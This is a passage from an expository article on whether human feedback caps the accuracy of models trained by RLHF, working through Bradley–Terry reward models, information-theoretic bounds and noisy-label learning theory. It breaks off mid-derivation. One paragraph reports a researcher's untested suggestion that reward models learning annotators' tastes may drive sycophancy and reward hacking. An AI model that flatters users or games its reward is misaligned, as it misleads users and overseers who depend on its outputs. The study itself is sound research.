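# Human supervision as an information bottleneck: whether human feedback sets a floor on error in learning from people

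## How models learn from human judgements, and how information is measured

Many machine-learning systems learn a task from people's judgements of it. A person labels a photograph, rates a translation or picks the better of two chatbot answers, and a training program adjusts the system until its outputs fit those judgements. This suits tasks that nobody can write down as a formula, such as being helpful or summarising a document fairly. However, the judgements cannot convey anything the person overlooked or had no means of expressing. Some researchers conclude that the error of such a system cannot fall below a fixed level however many judgements people supply, and others dispute this. Whether such a limit exists depends on how the training works and how much information a judgement conveys.

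### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a tenant pastes a long lease into a chatbot and asks how much notice she must give before moving out. The lease requires two months, but a later clause raises this to three for anyone leaving in winter. Answer A mentions both rules, while Answer B mentions only the two months but is warmer and reads more smoothly. An annotator, someone paid to compare such answers, reads both and picks the one he thinks is better.

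Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses clicks like this to train a model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which he still revises, divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions, since a raw model merely continues whatever text it receives. They then collect comparisons on many prompts and fit a reward model, which gives each answer to a prompt a single numerical score. Finally, the reward model scores the language model's answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The company collected human comparisons between its own models' outputs and used the preferences as the reward signal for fine-tuning GPT-3.

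The link between a click and a score comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p and assumes that a judge prefers A to B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B).

If each strength is the exponential of a score, p = e^r, this becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The predictions depend only on the gap between the scores. A gap of zero predicts an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Adding ten to every score doesn't change the predictions, so the scores have no natural zero.

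To fit the reward model, developers minimise a loss that for one comparison equals

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)),

where x is the prompt, y_c the answer that the annotator chose and y_r the one he rejected. The loss is small when the chosen answer already has much the higher score and large when the order is wrong. Say that 100 annotators compare the two lease answers and 75 choose A. The average loss is then lowest, at 0.56, when the gap is about 1.1, because σ(1.1) is 0.75. A gap of 3 would raise the average to 0.80, since each of the 25 dissenting clicks then costs a great deal. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the outcome in just these terms: training moves the reward model's win probabilities until they match the human win rates in the data.

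The procedure therefore trains the reward model to predict how often people choose A. If 75 annotators had preferred B for its pleasant prose, the same loss would have given B the higher score just as reliably, because no term in the loss refers to what the lease says. The same reward model also scores answers to every prompt, so it learns which features tend to win across thousands of comparisons. This can make its scores more accurate if careful annotators on other leases rewarded completeness, or less accurate if they rewarded charm.

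The final step has its own formula, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives in its standard form. Training looks for the language model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)).

The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it was before this step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Developers include the penalty because the score is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective", and optimising a proxy hard enough produces answers that score well for bad reasons. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model, but it still assumes the same Bradley–Terry link between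 choices and differences in reward, as Xing (2026) points out in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*.

People give feedback in other forms too. A label names a category and can be hard ("this is a dog") or soft ("most likely a dog, but possibly a wolf or a coyote"). *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals* uses this example to show that soft labels carry more information but cost more to collect. A rating places an answer on a scale, often from 1 to 5. Lambert reports that most teams reduce ratings to a chosen and a rejected answer, which discards the strength of the annotator's preference. Meta included that strength in the loss for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3, after the gains had shrunk. In a demonstration, a person writes a good answer for the model to imitate. Annotators can also mark a solution, or each step of its reasoning, as correct or incorrect.

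Human feedback is now only one part of the final stage of training a language model. Lambert describes RLHF alongside instruction fine-tuning, which uses demonstrations, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards correct answers on tasks where answers can be checked, such as mathematics. A program's test result is an auxiliary signal, meaning information about the right answer that does not come through a human judgement.

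### Targets, channels and two kinds of mistake

In the lease example, the learner should identify which answer serves the tenant better, given what the lease says. This is the latent target, written Y*, and it is latent because the feedback reveals only part of it. The supervision channel is everything between Y* and the click: the annotator's reading of the lease, his patience, his taste in prose and the two buttons on his screen. Its output is S. This vocabulary follows *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026), which treats Y* as a function of the input X, and S as a random draw whose probabilities depend on X and Y*. In that paper, Y* can be any standard of evaluation that people's feedback does not fully reveal, even if it is not an objective fact.

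*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) divides the human part of the channel into two stages. The person first forms an internal judgement, then expresses it as an observable signal. Information can be lost at either stage. An annotator may overlook the winter clause. Or he may notice it, weigh it against the friendlier tone of answer B and reach a nuanced view, but have only one click to express it.

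The risk of a predictor is its average loss on the true task, for instance the share of cases it gets wrong. Excess risk compares this with the best predictor available to the learner:

excess risk of f = R*(f) − min R*(g), taken over all available predictors g.

The subtraction matters because even the best predictor may get some cases wrong. If it errs on 4% of leases because their wording is too unclear, a learner that errs on 10% has an excess risk of 6 percentage points. An error floor is a positive excess risk that remains as the amount of human feedback grows without limit. A learner that improves slowly may have no floor. If its excess risk falls from 6 points to 2 as the data grow a hundredfold, it may be heading for zero or levelling off at 1.5, and a finite experiment is often not enough to determine which.

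Whether a floor on error exists depends heavily on the kind of mistake people make. A teacher adding up exam marks may skip a point or count one twice. These errors are random, meaning that they are independent from one occasion to the next and the right answer is still the most likely, so a second and third count will usually settle the total. A teacher who gives tidy handwriting a few extra marks makes a systematic error. He does it on every tidy script, and colleagues who share his taste will confirm the inflated mark. In the lease example, a slip of the mouse is a random error and a liking for smooth prose is a systematic one.

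Rodriguez Dominguez makes a similar distinction in an illustrative formula, where the human signal equals Y* plus noise that averages to zero, a distortion that depends on the input, and whatever a coarse or lossy description of Y* leaves out. This last term can make the target impossible to recover even when people give feedback carefully. If two versions of the target would produce exactly the same feedback, the target is non-identifiable, and no amount of that feedback will distinguish them.

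### How many bits one judgement carries

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s to study communication, can be used to study what a learner could achieve without first specifying how it computes. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, follow Shannon's maxim of "information first, then computation" by determining what the data make possible before choosing an algorithm. This approach is useful for studying the limits of human feedback because a larger model or a longer training run cannot supply information that is missing from the data.

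The basic quantity is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a quantity with possible values of probability p₁, p₂ and so on,

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has none. For a yes/no event of probability p the entropy is usually written H(p). Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about one quantity on learning another:

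I(Y*;S) = H(Y*) − H(Y*|S),

where H(Y*|S) is the uncertainty about Y* that remains, on average, once S is known.

Now take an invented judge who compares two answers. Each is equally likely to be the better one, and the judge picks correctly 75% of the time, whichever it is. Before the verdict the uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterwards, the answer that the judge picked has a 75% chance of being the better one, so the remaining uncertainty is

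H(0.25) = 0.25 × log₂ 4 + 0.75 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.50 + 0.31 = 0.81 bits.

(The lowest average loss in the earlier example, 0.56, is the same 0.81 bits in units of the natural logarithm.) One judgement from a judge who is right 75% of the time therefore carries 1 − 0.81, or about 0.19 bits. Information rises steeply with reliability. By the same formula, a judge who is right 60% of the time gives 0.03 bits per judgement, and one who is right 90% of the time gives 0.53.

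Xing calculated the same quantity for real judgements, using an existing dataset in which 25 people made 31,854 comparisons between two tilted bars. They chose the bar closer to a target angle, so the experimenters knew the right answer. One choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer, which by the formula above corresponds to a judge who is right about 82% of the time. It carried only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. The task is perceptual, so the figures may not transfer to chatbot answers, but they show that a choice can be fairly informative about the order of two options while giving almost no information about the size of the difference.

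An annotator who clicks at random between two answers produces labels that each have a full bit of entropy but carry no information about the target. Xing makes this point about reward modelling, where an even split of votes may mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much better and the annotators cannot see why, and a Bradley–Terry fit assigns a gap of zero in both cases. A judge who is wrong 75% of the time supplies 0.19 bits per judgement, the same as one who is right 75% of the time, because a learner that knew the error rate could reverse every verdict. The same data would mislead a learner that did not know it. Mutual information measures what a learner could extract if it knew exactly how the channel behaves, which may be more than an actual training procedure gets.

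A channel's capacity is the most information about the target that it can carry. For the 75% judge, it is 0.19 bits per judgement, reached when both answers are equally likely beforehand. Across a dataset, n independent judgements can carry up to n times 0.19 bits, but never more than 1 bit about any single yes/no question. Anyone who argues from a limit per judgement to a limit on the dataset has to justify that step.

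### From missing bits to mistakes

The data-processing inequality formalises the idea that a copy cannot hold more than its original. If the learner's final parameters Θ depend on Y* only through the human signal S, a situation written Y* → S → Θ, then

I(Y*;Θ) ≤ I(Y*;S).

The inequality holds because Θ adds no information about Y* once S is known, so anything Θ reveals about Y* was already in S. Cao applies it to his two-stage account of the annotator. The feedback contains no more information about what the person wants than their internal judgement did, and no more than they managed to express. The inequality in this form no longer applies if the learner also gets information about Y* from another source, such as a test result or earlier training.

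Fano's inequality converts a shortage of bits into a rate of error. When a learner must identify one of M equally likely options and has I bits of information about which it is,

P(error) ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M.

Identifying one of M options takes log₂ M bits, and a learner that receives far fewer must sometimes guess wrong. If one of 1,024 candidate rules for scoring answers is correct, identifying it takes 10 bits. Twenty verdicts from the 75% judge supply at most 3.8 bits, so the learner will name the wrong rule at least 52% of the time. With 48 verdicts the bound drops to zero, so this inequality no longer rules out success, although 48 may still not be enough.

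The result depends on what is substituted for I. In his version for reward learning, Xing sums an allowance for each label, so the total grows with the number of labels and the bound weakens. Cao substitutes a fixed capacity and obtains a lower bound on error that does not depend on the size of the dataset.

With only two options the simple form of Fano's inequality has no force, because the right-hand side is never above zero. The rate–distortion function does better there. It gives the fewest bits that allow an average error of at most D:

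R(D) = the minimum of I(Y*;Ŷ) over all ways of producing guesses Ŷ whose average error is at most D.

There is a minimum because guesses about Y* cannot be accurate without carrying information about it. Nokleby, Beirami and Calderbank (2016), in *Rate-Distortion Bounds on Bayes Risk in Supervised Learning*, interpret the rate-distortion function as the smallest number of bits a learner must extract from its training data to reach a given accuracy.

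For a fair yes/no target, the function is R(D) = 1 − H(D) for D between zero and one half. The target starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Given the guess, the only remaining uncertainty is whether the guess is wrong, which is at most H(D) bits. Setting 1 − H(D) equal to the 0.19 bits in one judgement gives D = 0.25. So a learner with one such judgement on a question and no other information must err at least 25% of the time, a rate it can achieve by copying the judge.

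A second independent judgement on the same question adds information without reducing the learner's error. The two verdicts agree 62.5% of the time, and when they do they are right nine times in ten. When they disagree, the learner has only a 50% chance of guessing correctly. Together they carry 0.33 bits, for which the rate–distortion function permits an error as low as 17%. The actual error stays at 25% because the extra information helps the learner know when to be confident but doesn't improve any of its guesses. A third judgement is needed to reduce the error, which falls to 16% under a majority vote. A lower bound of this kind rules out smaller errors but does not show that the bound can be reached, and a figure for one judgement is a poor guide to the error after a thousand.

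The bottleneck in human supervision is separate from the information bottleneck method, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 2000. That method compresses an input into a short representation that discards irrelevant detail and keeps what helps to predict some other quantity. Researchers have used it to study the internal layers of neural networks. The mathematics overlaps, and the rate–distortion function in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning* (2022) is equivalent to one from Tishby's method. But in that method the designer chooses what to compress and how far, whereas in human supervision information is lost before training begins, as the annotator reads and then clicks on an answer. Cao distinguishes his work from Tishby's, noting that the quantity of interest is the capacity of the channel between the person and the machine.

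## The case that human feedback caps accuracy however much is collected

Researchers who think that human feedback sets an error floor argue first that little of a person's judgement reaches the learner, and then that part of the target never enters the feedback at all. If so, collecting ten times as many labels would not supply the missing part. Cao and Rodriguez Dominguez have each set out a proof of this in a single-author preprint, a paper posted online without first going through peer review.

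### How little the feedback carries

A judge who picks the better of two answers 75% of the time supplies 0.19 bits per judgement. If he made 100,000 comparisons, each on a new pair, they would supply at most about 18,900 bits about which answers were better, compared with 100,000 bits from a judge who never erred. English text carries roughly 1 bit per character, so 18,900 bits is about as much information as 3,800 words of prose. A large preference dataset may therefore contain less information than its size suggests, though these figures are illustrative and come from neither preprint.

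People can put out information much faster than this. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits a second, while the senses take in about a billion. They count the different actions a person could take in a given time and ignore variations that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist strikes a key. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, which at 1 bit per character comes to 10 bits a second. They get a similar figure for perception from people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record-holder inspected it for 5.5 seconds, which makes about 12 bits a second. Other activities they survey range from about 5 bits a second in simple choice experiments to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects.

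According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), Sauerbrei and Pruszynski dispute the figure, arguing that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they believe accounts for most of the information a person handles. Their objection matters little here, because comparing two answers about a lease is deliberate thought.

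An annotator who spends a minute on the two answers can take in between 1,700 and 2,700 bits of text, at the reading speeds that Zheng and Meister list. He could type about 600 bits of comment in the same time, although not all of it would concern which answer is better. His click conveys at most 1 bit, and if he is right 75% of the time, it conveys 0.19 bits about what the learner needs to know. Most of the loss comes from the form of the feedback, since he could have conveyed far more by typing than by clicking.

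However, a limit on the rate of human feedback doesn't set a floor on error, because two annotators can supply more bits than one, and a long project more than a short one. It does limit speed. *Leverage Laws* (Loosmore, 2026) uses a ceiling on human output to argue that a person needs some minimum time to specify a new task to an AI agent.

Developers can also ask for a richer kind of label. *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*, by Ilia Sucholutsky and colleagues, compares hard labels with soft ones by counting the constraints they place on a learner. Each constraint has the form "x is closer to y than to z", where the three items may be pictures or the typical member of a class. The hard label "dog" places a picture closer to the typical dog than to the typical member of any other class. A soft label also puts the other classes in order. For n labels and k classes, the counts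 are

hard labels: n(k − 1) + n²(1 − 1/k)

soft labels: kn(k + n − 2) / 2.

With 1,000 pictures and ten classes, hard labels give 909,000 constraints and soft labels give about 5 million, or 5.5 times as many. By these formulas, this ratio is always roughly half the number of classes. The constraints cannot be added up as bits because they overlap heavily. The 1,000 hard labels have at most about 3,300 bits of entropy in total. Sucholutsky and colleagues assume that a soft label costs about k times as much to collect as a hard one, and conclude that hard labels make sense when data are plentiful and soft labels when there are few examples of each class.

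They also trained image classifiers on small sets of labelled pictures and measured cross-entropy, which is lower when a classifier's predicted probabilities are closer to the labels. With eight pictures per class, cross-entropy was 2.20 for hard labels and 2.12 for the best soft labels. With 80 per class, it was 1.80 and 1.67. But when they softened the hard labels by a fixed formula, which adds no information from people, cross-entropy was 2.13 with eight pictures per class and 1.71 with 80. Much of the gain in this test may therefore have come from the softening itself. The human soft labels had a clearer advantage on pictures very unlike those used in training.

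Richer labels carry more information per judgement, but a person still has to form each judgement, and according to Cao, that step has its own limit.

### Cao's lower bound

Cao starts from research on bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for judgements that are good enough. Each of his two stages, from what the person wants (Y*) to an internal judgement H and from H to the signal S, compresses its input and has a capacity, which may differ from one context x to another. (A context here is whatever the learner can also see, such as the prompt and the two answers.)

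cognitive capacity: C_cog(x) = max I(Y*;H | X = x)

articulation capacity: C_art(x) = max I(H;S | X = x)

total capacity: C(x) = min{C_cog(x), C_art(x)}

The maximum is over the ways the person can judge or express a judgement. C̄ is the average of C(x) over all contexts. By the data-processing inequality, the feedback carries at most C̄ bits about the target per judgement, on average.

With two buttons, the articulation capacity is at most 1 bit. Suppose the annotator skims the lease, and his internal judgement holds only half a bit of information about which answer serves the tenant better. The total capacity is then at most half a bit, and giving him a five-point scale would not raise it. Cao expects cognition to be the tighter of the two limits in most cases, but leaves measuring them to future work.

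Missing information causes mistakes only if the task requires it. Cao therefore builds a test case called a separable codebook, a list of M possible targets, each paired with a suitable action. Losses run from 0 to 1. The action paired with the true target has a loss of at most ε, and the action paired with any other target has a loss of at least ε + Δ. He also assumes that every action available to the learner can be matched to one entry on the list, and that its loss is at least ε + Δ whenever that entry's target is not the true one. This rules out a compromise action that does tolerably well on every target.

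The proof takes three steps. First, one of the M targets is drawn at random, with equal chances, and the learner chooses an action after seeing the feedback. If the action matches the wrong entry, the learner loses at least ε + Δ, so its average loss is at least ε + Δ times its chance of picking the wrong entry. Second, the feedback depends on the draw only through the target, so it carries at most C̄ bits about which entry was drawn. Third, Fano's inequality turns this shortage of bits into a minimum chance of error. The result is

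R ≥ (ε + Δ) × (1 − (C̄ + 1) / log₂ M).

R is the learner's average loss over the M targets, and the 1 and log₂ M come from Fano's inequality. When the right-hand side is negative, the bound is zero.

Take 1,024 candidate rules for scoring answers, and suppose that choosing the right rule costs nothing and choosing any other costs 1. Then ε is 0, Δ is 1 and log₂ M is 10. If the feedback carries 2 bits about which rule is right, the learner's error is at least

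1 − (2 + 1) / 10 = 70%.

The bound is fairly close to what a learner could achieve. If feedback revealed the complete rule one time in five and nothing otherwise, it would also carry 2 bits. A learner that guessed in the remaining cases would err just under 80% of the time.

The floor depends on the penalty for a wrong choice. Suppose the learner has to put five answers in order and loses a tenth of a point for each of the ten pairs it gets the wrong way round. There are 120 possible orders, but two of them can differ on a single pair, so Δ is 0.1. With the same 2 bits, the bound falls to about 6%.

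The inequality can also be turned round to give the capacity needed for a target level of loss r:

C̄ ≥ (1 − r / (ε + Δ)) × log₂ M − 1.

An error of 10% on the 1,024 rules requires at least 8 bits. With about a million rules, it would require at least 17. Cao treats log M as a measure of how complex people's values are, and infers that a system meant to serve people with many different values needs a proportionally better channel between those people and the machine.

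The number of labels doesn't appear in the bound. Cao concludes that, with the complexity of the values and the capacity fixed, "adding labels alone cannot cross the bound". His C̄ is a capacity per judgement, so the conclusion depends on whether C̄ also limits a learner that has seen a whole dataset. That is most plausible when annotators share a blind spot. If they all skim past the winter clause, they will prefer the warmer answer whether or not the lease contains it, and collecting more clicks will reveal nothing more about the clause.

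### Cao's upper bound

Cao pairs this floor with a ceiling from PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of learning theory that limits how far a model's error on new cases can exceed its error on the training data. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The developer first chooses a prior Q, a probability distribution over the model's possible parameters, before seeing any data. Training replaces it with another distribution, P. With probability at least 1 − δ,

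error on new cases ≤ error on training data + √((KL(P‖Q) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m),

where m is the number of judgements and both errors are averages over P. The KL term measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point, here in units of the natural logarithm. If it is 500, with 100,000 judgements and δ set at 5%, the error on new cases is at most 5 percentage points above the training error. A model that has moved further could have fitted more accidents of its data, so the guarantee is weaker.

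The bound itself is standard. Cao adds a limit on the KL term that involves the same capacity as his floor:

average KL ≤ m·C̄ + m·I(Y*;X) + ρ + KL(p(Θ)‖Q).

The first term on the right is the most information that m judgements can convey about their targets. The second is what the contexts reveal about the targets without any feedback. The residual ρ is what the parameters retain about the particular dataset beyond the targets, and the last term measures how far the prior is from the typical result of training.

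Cao calls the range between the two bounds the Alignment Performance Interval, and the model's true error lies within it. This requires both bounds to apply to the same error. The training data must come from the same codebook as the lower bound, and the training loss must equal the expected true loss given the feedback. Computing that loss requires knowing how the feedback relates to the target, which is rarely possible in practice. Cao acknowledges that without these conditions, or another assumption linking the bounds, they concern different quantities.

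The upper bound is also weaker than the word "interval" suggests. The limit on the KL term grows in proportion to m, so substituting it into the formula leaves a margin that more data doesn't shrink. At 0.19 bits per judgement, ignoring the other terms, this margin is about 26 percentage points. A higher capacity would lower the floor but widen the margin. The true KL term may be far smaller than its limit, in which case the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound is much tighter.

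Cao uses the same reasoning to explain some familiar faults in chatbots. Feedback contains a limited amount of information about the target, along with information about other things, such as the annotators' habits. Once a model has learned what the feedback can teach it about the target, a powerful training procedure can still reduce the training loss by fitting the other information. In the lease example, the reward model would learn more and more precisely how much warmth annotators like. Cao suggests that this may contribute to sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, and to reward hacking, where it finds ways to score well without doing the task. He presents this as an interpretation of other researchers' reports and does not test it.

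### Three ways to lose the target

Rodriguez Dominguez calls his version of the limit Human-Bounded Intelligence. He divides what goes wrong in human feedback into annotation noise, preference distortion and semantic compression. In symbols, his illustrative formula for numerical feedback is

S = Y* + ε_H + b_H(X) + (q_H(Y*) − Y*).

Here ε_H is the noise, b_H(X) is the distortion, and q_H(Y*) is what remains of the target after the person has expressed it in the available words or scale.

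Suppose an answer deserves 3.4 points out of 5. The rating form accepts only whole numbers, and this compression takes off 0.4. Raters add 0.8 on average because they like the answer's tone. One tired rater takes off another 0.3, so his rating works out at 3.5, which happens to be nearly right. Averaging over a thousand raters removes the effect of tiredness but leaves the other two errors, so the result is more precise but, at 3.8, further from the true value than the tired rater's score.

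Rodriguez Dominguez holds that all three components, including the noise, contribute to the floor. This is a strong claim, because the noise in his formula averages to zero. He describes the formula as heuristic, and his main theorem doesn't use it. The theorem compares the true risk R* with the human risk R_H, the average training loss measured against the human signal S. Training reduces the human risk, but the developer cares about the true risk.

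He makes three assumptions:

1. Everything the learner finds out about Y* during training comes through the human channel.
2. Training succeeds, in the sense that the learner's human risk approaches the lowest value available as the number of judgements n grows.
3. The predictors with the lowest human risk are not the predictors with the lowest true risk. Even the best of them has an excess risk of at least γ_H, which is greater than zero.

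The last assumption matters most. Suppose a learner must choose between two rules for judging answers about leases. The completeness rule favours the more complete answer and errs on 4% of cases, while the warmth rule favours the warmer answer and errs on 10%. Annotators' clicks agree with the completeness rule 70% of the time and with the warmth rule 75% of the time. The warmth rule therefore has the lower human risk, although its true risk is 6 percentage points higher, so γ_H is 0.06. A learner with twenty clicks might choose the completeness rule by luck, but a learner with a million will almost certainly choose the warmth rule.

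Theorem 1 states this in general form. Under the three assumptions and some technical conditions,

lim inf E*(f_n) ≥ γ_H > 0 as n → ∞,

where f_n is the predictor trained on n judgements and E* is its excess risk. The limit inferior, or lim inf, is the lowest level to which the excess risk keeps returning as n grows. If it is positive, the learner may do better for a while but cannot stay below that level.

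By the second assumption, the predictors' human risk approaches its minimum as the data increase. One of the technical conditions then ensures that any predictor f_∞ to which the sequence of predictors keeps coming arbitrarily close has the lowest possible human risk. By the third assumption, f_∞ has an excess risk of at least γ_H. The proof must also show that the predictors approaching f_∞ do not do better than f_∞ itself. For this, Rodriguez Dominguez assumes that the true risk is lower semicontinuous, which means that it cannot jump upwards at the limit. If f_∞ has an excess risk of 6 points, predictors close enough to it cannot stay at 3. Their excess risk therefore cannot settle below γ_H, which proves the theorem.

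The theorem is general because it doesn't depend on the size of the model, the training algorithm or the kind of feedback. A larger model or a better optimiser would only bring the learner closer to a predictor that best fits people's feedback but isn't the most accurate on the task. However, the floor on error is positive because of the third assumption, and the theorem doesn't show which real tasks satisfy it.

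### The rate–distortion version

Theorem 4 reaches a floor by counting bits instead. Under the first assumption, the data-processing inequality applies to the learned parameters Θ, so

I(Y*;Θ) ≤ I(Y*;S) = C_eff,

where C_eff is what Rodriguez Dominguez calls the effective capacity of human supervision. Now let D_Θ be the learner's average error, or more generally its average distortion, which measures how far its guesses are from the target. By the definition of the rate–distortion function, the learner must hold at least R(D_Θ) bits about the target. Combining the two inequalities gives

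R(D_Θ) ≤ C_eff.

A smaller distortion always requires more bits over the range that matters here, so the inequality can be inverted:

D_Θ ≥ R⁻¹(C_eff) = D_H.

D* is the lowest distortion a learner could reach with full information. If reaching it takes more than C_eff bits, then D_H is greater than D*. Finally, Rodriguez Dominguez converts distortion into risk by assuming that excess risk is at least a positive constant c times the gap in distortion, which gives excess risk a floor of c(D_H − D*).

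Suppose a target is equally likely to be yes or no, and a fully informed learner would still err 4% of the time. Matching that error rate requires 1 − H(0.04), or about 0.76 bits, of information about the target. If the feedback channel supplies only 0.19 bits, the learner will err at least 25% of the time. If each percentage point of extra error adds a point of excess risk, the floor on excess risk is 21 points. With 0.5 bits, the minimum error would be 11% and the floor 7 points.

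Unlike Theorem 1, this version gives a size for the floor, and it does not assume that people's feedback favours the wrong predictor. It does assume that C_eff is the right amount of information for a learner trained on many judgements. In the model, S is the signal for a single case, so, as with Cao's bound, it is an open question whether the theorem applies to a whole dataset.

Rodriguez Dominguez derives further floors on error from operator theory, PAC-Bayes theory, causal inference, category theory and a game-theoretic model of RLHF, and he attributes them all to the information that human supervision loses. The floor holds when people are the only source of information about the target, and he argues that other signals, such as program tests, can lower or remove it.

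## The case that random mistakes cost more labels, not accuracy

Rodriguez Dominguez lists random annotation noise among the causes of an error floor. But statistical learning theory, the study of how many examples a learner needs, implies that random mistakes need not create one. If every judgement is more likely to be right than wrong, and the mistakes are independent, enough judgements will bring the error as close to zero as desired. The number required can be large, though, and independence is a hard condition to meet.

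### Many votes on one question

Take the judge who is right 75% of the time, and put the same question to several judges like him. A majority of five is wrong about 10% of the time, and a majority of twenty-five about 0.3%. For five judges, the calculation adds up the chances that three, four or all five of them err:

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104.

Let η be the chance that a judge errs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives for n judges

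P(majority wrong) ≤ e^(−n(1 − 2η)²/2).

The quantity 1 − 2η is the judge's margin, his chance of being right minus his chance of being wrong. Halving the margin quadruples the number of judges needed, because the formula squares it. By this formula, bringing the majority's error below 1% takes 15 judges who each err 10% of the time, 37 who err 25% of the time, or 231 who err 40% of the time. The formula overestimates the number needed; at 25%, 19 judges are enough.

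### One vote on each of many questions

Collecting nineteen opinions on every pair of answers would be expensive. It is also unnecessary when the same rule determines which answer is better in many pairs, because a label on any of those pairs is evidence about the rule.

Suppose that the more complete lease answer is always the better one, and that the learner must choose between the completeness rule and the warmth rule, which picks the better answer on only 60% of pairs. Each pair comes from a different tenant and gets a single click. Where the two rules agree, the click does nothing to separate them. On the other 40% of pairs, the click is in effect a vote for one rule or the other, and it is right 75% of the time. After 25 such pairs the wrong rule is ahead with a probability of 0.3%, exactly as if twenty-five judges had voted on one pair. (In the earlier example, where the warmth rule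 won however many clicks came in, the annotators' mistakes leaned towards warmth. Here they don't lean either way.)

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, turned this idea into a general result. A learner has a list of N rules, one of them correct, and chance flips the label on each example with probability η. The correct rule then disagrees with the labels at rate η. A rule that is wrong on a fraction ε of cases disagrees with them more often, at rate

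η(1 − ε) + (1 − η)ε = η + ε(1 − 2η).

Noise shrinks the difference between the two rules from ε to ε(1 − 2η), but the correct rule stays in front. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements will, with probability at least 1 − δ, end up with one that errs on less than ε of cases, provided it has at least

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

labels. Flipped labels therefore raise the number needed by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)². The table applies the formula to the 1,024 candidate rules of the last section, with ε and δ both at 5%.

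| Flip rate η | Factor 1/(1 − 2η)² | Labels sufficient for 1,024 rules | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8,500 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 13,300 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 34,000 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 212,000 | 0.03 |

The last column comes from the entropy formula. A label with a flip rate of 0.4 carries about a thirty-fourth of the information in a clean one, which is close to the factor of 25. Learning theory and the information-theoretic argument therefore give similar estimates of how much a noisy label is worth, but they lead to different conclusions. When all the labels concern one rule and their errors are independent, the bits add up, and 34,000 labels at 0.19 bits each supply far more than the 10 bits needed to identify one rule among 1,024.

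The result holds only if the correct rule is on the list. The same derivation works if the flip rate varies from case to case, as long as it never exceeds some η below one half. For models with continuous parameters, a measure of the model's flexibility replaces ln N. Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally intractable, but Angluin and Laird gave an efficient method for one important family, the k-CNF formulas. A k-CNF formula is a set of conditions that must all hold, where any one of up to k simple facts is enough to satisfy each condition.

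### Uneven mistakes and unequal annotators

Random mistakes can still mislead a naive learner if they are more common in one direction. Suppose annotators checking answers for policy violations miss 40% of the real ones and wrongly flag 5% of the clean answers. If 70% of answers of a certain type are violations, the annotators will flag 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 43.5%, of the answers of that type. A learner that predicts the more frequent label will call all of them clean, even with a million more labels from the same annotators.

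The remedy is to undo the known error rates. Let ρ₁ be the chance that a true yes receives the label no, and ρ₀ the chance that a true no receives the label yes. In the example, (0.435 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.4) recovers the true 70%. Natarajan and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, built the same correction into the loss. If L_yes and L_no are the losses that a prediction would incur under each true answer, training uses

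for a label of yes: [(1 − ρ₀)L_yes − ρ₁L_no] / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

for a label of no: [(1 − ρ₁)L_no − ρ₀L_yes] / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss that the true label would have given. If both flip rates are 25% and a wrong prediction has a loss of 1, agreeing with the label scores −0.5 and disagreeing scores 1.5. A correct prediction agrees with the label three times in four, so it averages 0, while a wrong one averages 1. At 40%, the two scores become −2 and 3, which are five times as far apart as without noise. The number of labels needed for a steady average grows with the square of this gap, so it is again 25 times as large as without noise.

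The correction requires the annotators' error rates, but there is no answer key to measure them against. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate them from the labels alone when several annotators label the same items. Their method starts with provisional answers, such as the majority votes, and compares each annotator's labels with them to estimate how often that annotator makes each kind of mistake. It then re-estimates the probable answers, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

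A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose three annotators answer yes/no questions and make independent errors, equally often in both directions. Write c for an annotator's margin (1 − 2η). Two annotators agree on a fraction a of questions, where

2a − 1 = c₁ × c₂.

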